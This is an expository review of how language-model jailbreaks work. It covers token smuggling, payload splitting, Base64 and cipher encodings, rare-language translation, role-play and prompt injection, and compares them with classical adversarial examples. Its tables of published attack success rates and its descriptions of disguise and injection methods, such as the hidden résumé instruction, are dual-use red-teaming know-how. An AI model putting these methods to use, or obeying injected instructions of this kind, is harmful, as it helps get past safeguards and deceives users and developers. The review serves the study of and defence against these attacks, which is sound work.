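People use the name "token smuggling" for three different cases. In the first, the split question passes the input filter but the model declines it, so the user has beaten the filter without jailbreaking the assistant. In the second, the assistant has no filter and the model answers the split question after declining the plain one, so the user has beaten the model's refusal. In the third, the developers relied on the filter and never trained the model to decline, so any disguise works if it passes the filter and the model can read it.

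The published tests differ in the same way. HackAPrompt mostly concerns filters and developers' instructions. In its seventh challenge, competitors had to make a model say "I have been PWNED" despite a word list and a developer's instructions, which included an order not to use the banned words. The phrase is harmless, so safety training gives a model little reason to refuse it. The competitors' success is therefore good evidence that people can get around word lists, but it provides little evidence about refusals.

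Wei and colleagues took requests that the models normally refused and counted how often a disguised version got a harmful answer. Payload splitting succeeded on about a third of 32 requests with GPT-4 and on more than half with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. So splitting can get past both trained refusals and word lists, at least in models from early 2023. Kang and colleagues' success rates cover all three of OpenAI's safeguards together, so they don't show which ones splitting defeated.

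The usual explanations also concern different safeguards. Learn Prompting says token smuggling works because a disguised word no longer matches the filter's list. In a separate entry on payload splitting, Schulhoff says that attack works because the model supposedly concentrates on the puzzle and stops applying moderation. The first explanation follows from how a simple word list works, but the second is a hypothesis about how a neural network behaves, which only experiments on models can test.

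An experimenter can test whether splitting a question overcomes the model's refusal, as well as getting past the input filter, by switching the filter off and sending the question both plain and split. If the model answers the plain question, there was no refusal to overcome. If it declines the plain question but answers the split one, the splitting overcame the refusal. Sending a permitted question split in the same way shows whether the model can understand split text at all. Wei and colleagues included a control of this kind, a harmless question whose answer was a unicorn.

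A filter that is a language model may be able to rejoin the pieces, which makes the difference between filters and refusals less sharp. But as Wei and colleagues point out, a filter cannot flag a message that only the more capable chat model can decode. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) reports that this gap still existed in commercial chat services, whose filters were much lighter than their chat models.

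### Role-play and persuasion

Many jailbreaks state the request openly. In role-play, the user asks the model to play a character or write a story in which the forbidden content appears. For the toy assistant, this could be a scene in which a zookeeper tells a visitor where penguins nest. The message contains the word "penguins", so the input filter blocks it. With the filter off, the model can read the request without decoding anything. If it answers, it probably does so because the fictional setting made a reply seem acceptable.

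*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a harmless pair of such framings, in which the user wants advice on protecting creative work from piracy. One casts the model as a consultant on a film script, and the other asks for a forum post to use in a documentary drama. Both state the goal in plain English.

Persuasion also leaves the request readable. The user gives the model reasons to comply, such as claiming to be an ornithologist with an urgent deadline. Peláez-González and colleagues classify persuasion and role-play under competing objectives, in which a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues also classify role-play this way.

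*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines this kind of attack, which it calls semantic, more strictly. The prompt must be fluent text, about as predictable to a language model as ordinary writing, and must contain no short string whose removal would disable the attack. These conditions separate role-play from adversarial suffixes, which are usually gibberish and which a defender can cut off. The definition works less well for token smuggling, because a fluent translation of the penguin question into a rare language could meet both conditions even though an English word list would miss it. A more useful test is whether the safeguard can read the request as it stands. It can read the zookeeper scene but may not be able to read the translation.

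Attackers can combine the two approaches, as Kang and colleagues did when they put a split request inside a fictional framing. The success rate of such a prompt does not measure how well either technique works alone.

### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection, as most people now use the term, the attacker is a third party whose text overrides the instructions of the user or developer. For example, the owner of a web page about Antarctica might hide an instruction in it for assistants to recommend a certain travel agency. A user who asks the toy assistant to summarise that page has requested nothing forbidden and is the one the attack deceives.

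Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. They also recognise a direct form, in which users type the overriding instructions themselves. Schulhoff and colleagues note that the HackAPrompt entries were direct prompt injections by this definition.

People used the terms more loosely in early 2023. In VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, Albert listed "prompt injection by splitting adversarial prompts into pieces" among the techniques for jailbreaking GPT-4. That phrase combines a technique (splitting) with a type of attack (prompt injection), but splitting can also be used in other types of attack.

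*Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes a case of splitting without a jailbreak. A company uses a language model to screen job applications, and an applicant splits up an instruction to rate them highly, whatever their qualifications, and scatters the fragments through the sections of a résumé. No fragment looks suspicious by itself, but the model combines them when it summarises the résumé and may follow the instruction. The attack doesn't need to overcome a refusal, because models aren't safety-trained to refuse to praise job applicants.

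## Why safety training misses requests the model can still read

A model that refuses a plain question but answers a disguised version of it can read both. *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, attributes this failure to mismatched generalization, in which a model learns to read more kinds of text than it learns to refuse.

### The argument premise by premise

Pretraining uses far more text, and far more kinds of text, than safety training. Web pages contain misspellings, word games, computer encodings and many languages, so a large model learns to read all of them to some extent.

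Models also learn to refuse mainly from plain requests. Wei and colleagues say that safety training probably contains nothing as unnatural as an encoded instruction, though they could not inspect OpenAI's or Anthropic's data. For languages, public datasets support their view. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found no safety examples on self-harm or sexual content collected natively in Hausa or Swahili, and no examples at all on self-harm in Hausa. French coverage of these subjects is also thin, so a language's rarity doesn't fully explain the gaps.

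The argument also needs a third premise, that the ability to follow instructions carries over to unfamiliar text further than refusal does. Otherwise, a model trained to refuse in English might refuse in every language it can read. Refusal does carry over to some extent. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in Italian, the same as in English. But if the ability to follow instructions carries over further, there are inputs that the model understands and does not refuse. The toy assistant, for example, learned from ordinary English to decline penguin questions and from puzzles and computer code to rejoin split words, but nothing in its training connected the two.

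Only this last premise is disputed. How far refusal carries over has to be measured, and the result can change with each new model.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a separate weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that safety training covers with too few examples. The difference from mismatched generalization, where training includes no such examples, is one of degree.

### Competing objectives

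Wei and colleagues describe another cause that involves no disguise. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a user asks the toy assistant in plain English where penguins nest and tells it to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. That instruction is harmless, so the assistant tends to follow it. Text that begins with cheerful agreement rarely turns into a refusal, so the most likely continuation is an answer about penguins.

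When objectives conflict, the model has been trained to refuse this kind of question, but its other training outweighs the refusal. Wei and colleagues doubt that more data would resolve the conflict, because the training method itself trades safety against other aims. For instance, the method they take as the basis for GPT-4 penalises the model for drifting too far from its base version, even during safety training. More data should help more when the problem is a mismatch, where the model can read forms of request that its safety training didn't cover. Adding safety examples in those forms should narrow the gap.

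### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's safety tests. They labelled every reply by hand. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the 32 requests.

| Method | Cause it draws on | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 unclear | Claude v1.3 answered | Claude v1.3 unclear |
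|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | none | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Payload splitting | mismatch | 34 | 28 | 59 | 16 |
| Base64, question and answer | mismatch | 34 | 0 | 38 | 6 |
| Letter-substitution cipher | mismatch | 16 | 62 | 3 | 91 |
| Symbols in place of letters | mismatch | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions that rule out refusing | competing objectives | 25 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Agreeable opening | competing objectives | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
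| A popular role-play prompt | competing objectives | 75 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best combination for each model | both | 94 | 3 | 84 | 16 |

Each request accounts for 3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The best combinations also succeeded on a further 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at rates of 93 per cent for GPT-4 and 89 per cent for Claude.

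The evidence for competing objectives includes good controls. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, that attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent. When they reversed the instructions that ruled out refusing, the success rate of that attack fell from 25 per cent to zero.

The 34 per cent result for Base64 is harder to interpret. When Wei and colleagues encoded the question but did not ask for an encoded answer, GPT-4 answered only three to five of the requests (9 to 16 per cent), compared with one in plain text. Most of the effect depended on the answer being encoded too. They take this as a sign that what the model has already written influences whether it refuses. If so, the 34 per cent reflects more than a failure to recognise a disguised question.

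Claude v1.3 provides clearer evidence that the two causes are distinct. There are signs that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. This training stopped the popular role-play prompt entirely but did little against the other attacks, and the model still answered 38 per cent of the Base64 requests and 59 per cent of the split ones.

The evidence for these two causes is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody outside the companies could examine the models or their training data.

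### Decoding and not refusing

A disguised request succeeds only if the model decodes it and then does not refuse:

P(success) = P(decodes) × P(does not refuse, given that it has decoded)

A stronger disguise usually pushes the two factors in opposite directions. The numbers below are invented for the toy assistant.

| Disguise of the penguin question | Decodes | Does not refuse | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
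| Light | 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Heavy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The danger is greatest when the disguise is heavy enough that the assistant doesn't recognise a penguin question but light enough that it can still read it. A lighter disguise fails because the assistant still recognises the question, and a heavier one fails because the assistant can't read it.

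Yong and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show a similar peak. They translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate and sorted the replies into answers, refusals and unclear replies. If an unclear reply means that the model failed to decode the request, we can calculate both factors from the percentage of replies in each group.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Decoded | Not refused, if decoded |
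|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 | 88 | 49 |
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 | 70 | 76 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 | 33 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 | 34 | 47 |

Attacks succeeded most often in Zulu, which GPT-4 read fairly well and seldom refused. Guarani doesn't fit this pattern, since GPT-4 read it about as poorly as Hmong but refused much more often. The split between unclear replies and the rest is also only a rough guide to whether GPT-4 understood a request, because some unclear replies translated the request into English, which takes at least some understanding.

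"Answered" is a generous word for some of these replies. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their own scoring rule has the same two-part form as the calculation above:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful scores zero, just like a refusal.

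Souly and colleagues then measured how jailbreaks affect a model's ability separately from refusal. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. Refusal wasn't a factor in either test, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to degrade the answers most. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found the same weakness particularly with ciphers and rare languages, which produced much less useful answers than their low refusal rates would suggest.

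The two factors can also cancel out and hide an effect. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), attacks with and without a simple cipher had about the same success rate over all attempts. But the cipher almost doubled the success rate among attempts where the model understood the question.

### Rare languages

Translation is a useful test of the mismatch account because a translated request is ordinary, fluent text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages often used in pretraining. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the English requests. GPT-4's rate rose to 3.6 per cent in the common languages and 10.2 per cent in the rare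 ones, and ChatGPT's rose to 4.3 and 14.9 per cent.

These rates are far below Yong and colleagues' 53 per cent for Zulu, but the two studies used different requests and different sets of languages. In Bengali, which both included, GPT-4's rates were close, at 12.7 and 13.3 per cent.

When Deng and colleagues added a popular English role-play prompt to the translated requests, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose to 81 per cent, and the rarity of the language made little difference. English requests with the same prompt reached 72 per cent, so translation added little once competing objectives had overcome most refusals.

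A low attack success rate in a rare language does not necessarily mean that the model is safe in that language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers scored comprehension separately from harm. Refusal rates reached 69 per cent in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba, because the models had not understood the requests. Aya 101 understood only 28 per cent of the Yoruba requests, despite having been trained on 101 languages. GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, had an attack success rate 23 points higher in Yoruba than in English.

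### Recognition without refusal

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have interpreted the words correctly but failed to detect the harm, or detected the harm but failed to refuse. The reply looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined the internals of three open models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion weights.

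Across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in common languages, 78.9 per cent in moderately common ones and 43.9 per cent in rare ones. They refused only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests in the rare languages. The language model that classified the replies tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates may be lower.

The researchers then recorded h(x), the list of numbers inside the network once it has read the last token of a request x. They averaged these lists over harmful requests (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N), using only common languages, and took the direction from one average to the other:

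v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The harmfulness score of a new request is s(x) = h(x) · v, which measures how far the request's numbers, h(x), point in the direction v. This direction also affects whether a model refuses. When the researchers removed it from each model's calculations, refusals of harmful requests fell almost to zero in one model and below 15 per cent in the other two.

A direction learned from common languages also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in rare languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, even where the model usually failed to refuse. But harmful requests in rare languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. Artificially adding the direction restored many refusals, but not all.

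So recognition of harm carries over to rare languages better than refusal does, which makes the account of Wei and colleagues more precise. The model detects the harm in the request, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Only a small correction seems to be needed. Aziz and colleagues adjusted the models using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, which widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

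*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also attributes the failure to the link between understanding and refusal. One of its models, AfriqueQwen, complied with harmful requests most noticeably in English, as Llama 3.3 did in the 60-language study by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, so rarity is not the only thing that weakens refusal.

### Whether more capable models are more exposed

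Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove mismatched generalization and may make it worse. They compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 per cent of the Base64 requests, but it was no safer than GPT-4, since 91 per cent of its replies were unclear and it also failed a harmless question in the same encoding. GPT-4 was vulnerable to Base64 requests because it could read them. Role-play was less effective against GPT-4, with the popular prompt working on 75 per cent of requests, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

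Newer models can read much more encoded text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, lost 7.7 per cent when allowed to reason at length. Decoding ability explains much of the difference. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, Opus 4.5 read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79).

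These accuracy figures bear on the first factor in the calculation, the chance that the model decodes the request, and not on whether it refuses. Suppose the toy assistant's successor decodes the heavy disguise 70 per cent of the time instead of 10. If it still fails to refuse in 90 per cent of those cases, the attack's success rate rises from 0.09 to 0.63. If better safety training cuts that failure rate to 10 per cent, the success rate falls to 0.07, below the original 0.09. Extra capability barely changes the success rate for the light disguise, which the old assistant already decoded 95 per cent of the time.

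More capable models are thus more vulnerable only when they can read a disguise that earlier models could not and their refusals have not kept up. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that newer models could read codes that older ones could not, and that their refusals were weaker in those codes unless they first reasoned in plain language. Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

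### Shallow refusal

A rival account attributes the weakness to how the model answers rather than how it handles the request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

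The opening words of a refusal are enough to prevent most harmful replies. The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers made its replies start with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. They also gave the safety-trained models the first tokens of a harmful answer. The models completed it more often as the opening grew longer, from almost never to more than half the time. The next-token probabilities of the trained and base models differed most over the first few tokens of such an answer.

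Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. A model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening itself, so training has none to correct.

This explains why a model that has begun to answer tends to finish, but not why it begins to answer a disguised penguin question when it would have opened its reply to the plain one with "I cannot". Something like mismatched generalization is still needed to explain that. The two accounts fit together in the Base64 tests, where encoding the answer as well as the question raised GPT-4's rate to 34 per cent. If refusal depends on a few familiar opening words, an encoded reply may avoid the point where those words would normally come.

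Training can make refusal depend on more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to adversarial suffixes and to attacks that supply the opening of its answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each successive token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression was 2.7 times as strong with a staged training schedule as with the standard method, averaged over three models.

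According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer the longer a harmful answer runs. These signs are clear only when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and are much fainter in the words of the answer itself. As with rare languages, the information is present but does not lead to a refusal.

### Whether later training has closed the gap

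Some known disguises have largely stopped working. Wei and colleagues collected their GPT-4 results in April and May 2023. Yong and colleagues tried the Base64 attack on the version of GPT-4 released that June, and it worked on one of their 520 requests. They suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards against it, though the two studies also used different requests.

Plain translation has also become less effective as an attack. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent harmful requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful replies to more than 10 per cent of requests in any language, with rates of 17.4 per cent in isiZulu and 13.0 per cent in Kiswahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were not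 statistically significant. With just 47 requests, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Longer conversations worked much better, with success rates of 53 to 84 per cent in English, so their success did not depend on translation. Marx and Dunaiski argue that poor machine translation lowers the rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where many replies were gibberish. When native speakers took over the conversations, success in isiZulu rose from 49 to 62 per cent. It also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

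These low rates for single translated requests contrast with the 43.9 per cent refusal rate that Aziz and colleagues measured in rare languages. Aziz and colleagues tested small, open models, and commercial developers may have done more multilingual safety training. Among newer open models in the 60-language study, translation got past Olmo 3.1's refusals far more often than Qwen3.5's.

All of this is consistent with mismatched generalization, which predicts that refusal will improve wherever safety training is extended. Deng and colleagues tested that prediction by training ChatGPT further on safety examples in several languages, which the model itself had generated. Its unsafe answers to translated requests fell from an average of 10.2 per cent to 4.0 per cent, and from 80.9 per cent to 60.0 per cent with the role-play prompt added. The model also became somewhat less useful.

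A model that keeps refusing requests under disguises its developers never trained it on would count against this account. Qwen3.5 may be an example, but that depends on which languages its safety training included. Rivasseau's result supports the account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that disguises a model resists one at a time may still work in combination, because the combination is unlike anything in the safety data. Ten disguises can be combined in 1,013 ways, even ignoring their order, so developers cannot train on every combination. Many combinations have so far been too garbled for a model to read, but that protection shrinks as models get better at decoding.

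## How the two attacks differ by definition

The definitions of the two attacks differ on whether the model interprets the input correctly and on how far the attacker may change the input. Mismatched generalization explains token smuggling as a failure to refuse a request that the model has understood. In an adversarial example, the model misinterprets the input, as when a network labels a cat "guacamole."

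### The definitions in symbols

Let o(x) be the correct label of a picture x, meaning the label people would give it. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, write the classical definition with such a function. In the notation used so far, x′ is an adversarial example if there is a test picture x for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′)

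Here o(x) replaces y, and the bound ε replaces C(x). The only new condition is that the classifier must label the original picture correctly.

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak through a pair of prompts. P is a request that safety training has taught the model M to refuse, and P′ is the modified prompt that the attacker sends instead. The attack succeeds if

M(P′) is an on-topic answer to P

The formula contains no distance between P and P′ and no correct answer to P′. Token smuggling adds a condition about understanding. If r(P) stands for what the model takes a prompt to be asking, a disguise works when

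r(P′) = r(P), M(P) is a refusal, and M(P′) answers P

Nobody can measure r directly in a model, so researchers infer it from the model's replies. M can be the model alone or the model with its filters.

| | Classical adversarial example | Token-smuggling jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | A wrong label | An answer that the developers forbid |
| What counts as success | The label differs from the correct one | The reply answers the original request, in the opinion of a person or a judge model |
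| Whether a correct answer exists | Yes, the label people would give | No single one, since many different refusals would do |
| Limit on changes to the input | Usually a number, such as 8/255 per colour value | Usually no number, but the model must still be able to recover the request |
| Whether the model must understand the input | No, the attack works because the model misreads it | Yes |
| How attackers find it | Mostly by computer search, often with gradients | Mostly by hand, from knowledge of what models can read |

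The last row describes common practice and is not part of either definition. Wei and colleagues note that people can usually see how a jailbreak works, and that one method often serves for many different requests. An attacker usually computes an image perturbation for one picture, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe universal perturbations, each a single small change that makes a network misclassify most pictures.

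### Why adversarial examples need a bound

"Guacamole" is the right label for some pictures and wrong for others, so nobody can tell from the label alone whether the classifier has made a mistake. If an attacker swaps the cat in a picture for a dog and the network answers "dog", the output has changed but the network is right. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this swap as the reason image researchers limit how much an attacker can change a picture, because after a small change they can reuse the original label.

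The requirement on a classifier is therefore

for every x′ in C(x), f(x′) = o(x)

The toy assistant's makers want something of a different form:

for every P′, M(P′) contains no facts about penguins

Whether a jailbreak has succeeded depends only on the model's reply. If a safeguard is meant to stop the model from explaining where penguins nest, a reply that explains it is a failure, whether the user changed one letter of a question or wrote ten pages of new text. A rule that the attacker may change at most five characters would exclude most jailbreaks, although their results would be just as unwelcome. Jailbreak researchers therefore usually set no limit on how much the input may change, as Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both observe.

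Some definitions do include a limit. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, has the jailbreak attacker maximise an attack loss subject to

S(D_adv, D_clean) ≥ τ

where D_adv is the set of attack prompts, D_clean is a set of harmless prompts, and S has to reach the threshold τ. If S measures similarity, the constraint makes the attack prompts resemble innocent ones, which helps them escape notice. It does not serve the purpose of the image bound, because a forbidden answer would be just as forbidden if the prompt looked suspicious.

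An attacker with no bound can replace the whole picture, and so should always defeat an image model's defence. Schwinn and colleagues describe how image researchers use this to check their own experiments. They remove the bound, and if the defence still appears to hold, something is wrong with the test. The check doesn't work for chat models, because an attacker who may type anything still has to find a prompt that gets the forbidden answer.

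Input-independence is an idealisation, though. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. If the toy assistant repeats a paragraph about penguin nests, its reply contains forbidden facts, but the user has learned nothing. Ruling out this case requires comparing the reply with the input. A sensible policy might also let the assistant translate a travel brochure that mentions penguins, so the same sentence would be acceptable in one conversation and not in another.

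Wei and colleagues' test also depends on the original request. If a disguised question about nests gets a reply about what penguins eat, the assistant has broken its makers' rule, but the reply is off topic and counts as unclear. So jailbreak tests often depend on the original request, but they don't require the new prompt to be close to it.

### Adversarial examples without a small-change limit

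In 2018, several researchers proposed dropping the small-change limit for adversarial examples too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to follow such rules and found no convincing case. For instance, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

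They also argue that numerical distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes most pixel values, often by a lot. They propose five sets of rules for what an attacker may submit, instead of a single bound.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
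| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguised face that has to pass a camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this idea. A defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the model's code and weights and may submit any picture. An attacker wins if every human judge agrees that the picture clearly shows one of the two and the model confidently labels it as the other. The first model to go unbeaten for 90 days would win the main prize.

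The model may abstain on any picture an attacker sends. To stop defenders from submitting a model that always abstains, the organisers required the model to answer at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures, and to get those right. Abstaining resembles refusal in a chat model, because a chat model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken but is also useless.

Song and colleagues tested what happens to existing defences without the limit. They trained a network to draw handwritten digits from scratch, rather than altering existing pictures, and searched for drawings that a classifier would misread. One classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that at most 5.8 per cent of attacks could succeed if the attacker changed each pixel by no more than a tenth of the brightness range. They collected drawings that this classifier got wrong and showed each one to five people. By majority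 vote, 88.8 per cent of the drawings were the digit that the researchers had intended. The guarantee was still correct, but it did not cover new drawings.

They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any x for which

o(x) ≠ f(x)

where x is a realistic picture. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) extends this to unrealistic pictures, provided that people can still recognise what they show.

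This definition drops the bound but keeps o(x). The picture still needs a correct label, and someone has to look at it to supply one because there is no nearby original to copy the label from. In a jailbreak test, people or judge models examine the model's reply instead. Unrestricted adversarial examples are therefore closer to jailbreaks than classical ones are, but whether the output is wrong still depends on the input.

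Most researchers kept the small-change limit anyway, according to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier version of the paper by Rando and colleagues. The limit lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. A classifier that fails under tiny changes is not robust, though one that withstands them may still fail in other ways.

### What a disguise has to preserve

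Smuggling has no numerical bound, but the model still has to recover the original request from the disguised one. This is the condition r(P′) = r(P).

As with attacks on text classifiers, counting changes is a poor way to check whether the meaning has stayed the same. Changing one letter turns "Where do penguins nest?" into a different question, "Where do penguins rest?", while translating the original into Finnish changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

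The condition also differs from the image bound in who must still understand the input. Athalye's altered cat must still look like a cat to people while the network misclassifies it. A smuggled request must still make sense to the model but may be unreadable to people, as Base64 is to most.

Of the rules that Gilmer and colleagues propose, smuggling best fits the one requiring inputs to carry certain content. They place malware under this rule because it has to keep working, whether or not a person can understand the code. The comparison with malware suits payload splitting, which took its name from malware. But a malware scanner is separate from the computer that runs the malware, whereas when a disguise gets past a trained refusal, the same model that decodes the request should have declined it.

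The category depends on who picks the request. A user who wants to know about penguins writes the question and can reword it freely. In a study with a fixed list of requests, the attacker has to preserve the content of each one, as in the pirated boxing match example. Gilmer and colleagues mention a similar distinction from spam research, between a spammer who wants to get any message past a filter and one who needs to deliver a particular message. The fixed list is harder because an attacker who fails with one request can't switch to an easier one.

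### Misreading and reading correctly

Wei and colleagues consider the attacker's goal a key difference between jailbreaks and the attacks studied in most research on adversarial examples. A jailbreak is meant to elicit an ability that the model has but its developers want to restrict, rather than to make the model err. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* likewise describes jailbreaks as overriding a model's policy, which goes beyond causing prediction errors.

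Suppose a researcher sends the toy assistant the split penguin question but asks it only to restate the question in plain words. If it writes "Where do penguins nest?", it has decoded the message correctly. An attack that relies on the disguise works only if the assistant can do this. InceptionV3, by contrast, can only give a label, and it gives the altered cat the wrong one.

Perfect understanding would rule out adversarial examples but not necessarily token-smuggling jailbreaks. If f(x) = o(x) for every picture, no adversarial examples exist, with or without a bound, because the definition requires f(x) and o(x) to differ. A chat model that understood every prompt perfectly might still answer every disguised question about penguins.

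"Reading correctly" has to mean recovering what the request asks for, but not necessarily recognising that the request is harmful. Aziz and colleagues found a weak signal of harm for rare languages, which one could call a partial misreading because the model understands the words but underestimates the harm. On that view, the contrast with adversarial examples is less sharp, though a model that mistook a harmful request for a question about something else would give the attacker nothing useful.

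### Whether a smuggled request is an adversarial example

The simplest argument that a token-smuggling jailbreak is an adversarial example has two premises: an adversarial example is any input that someone designs to make a model err, and answering a disallowed request is an error. A smuggled request is designed to get such an answer, so it would qualify.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), whose first author is Ian Goodfellow, uses this broad definition. Gilmer and colleagues adopt it too, while noting that much of the literature uses a narrower one. Under the broad definition, whether an input is an adversarial example depends on the attacker's intention. If a Zulu speaker asks a disallowed question in Zulu and the model fails to refuse, the question is not an adversarial example, because it wasn't designed as an attack. The same sentence is an adversarial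 example if an attacker translated the question into Zulu to get past the refusal.

The definition also applies beyond neural networks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can fool handwritten rules and people as well.

Whether answering is an error depends on whose standard applies. The assistant did what the user asked, and its reply about birds may be accurate, but it is an error by the standard of the developers, who wanted the assistant to decline. The choice of standard doesn't matter for the cat, because the developers, the attacker and any passer-by would all call it a cat.

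Developers' standards also differ, so the same output can breach policy in one model and be ordinary behaviour in another. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of copyright. Some safety tests count reproducing a protected text as a failure, but some models have no specific training against this and may do it without any attack.

When a chatbot treats two equivalent prompts differently, something has gone wrong, but one needs the developers' policy to determine which reply is the mistake. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that replaces a forbidden word with a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses the plain prompt but answers the disguised one. The researchers argue that the two prompts mean exactly the same and that the chatbot should have treated them alike. Someone who finds the penguin ban silly could agree, but say that the chatbot erred when it refused the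 plain question.

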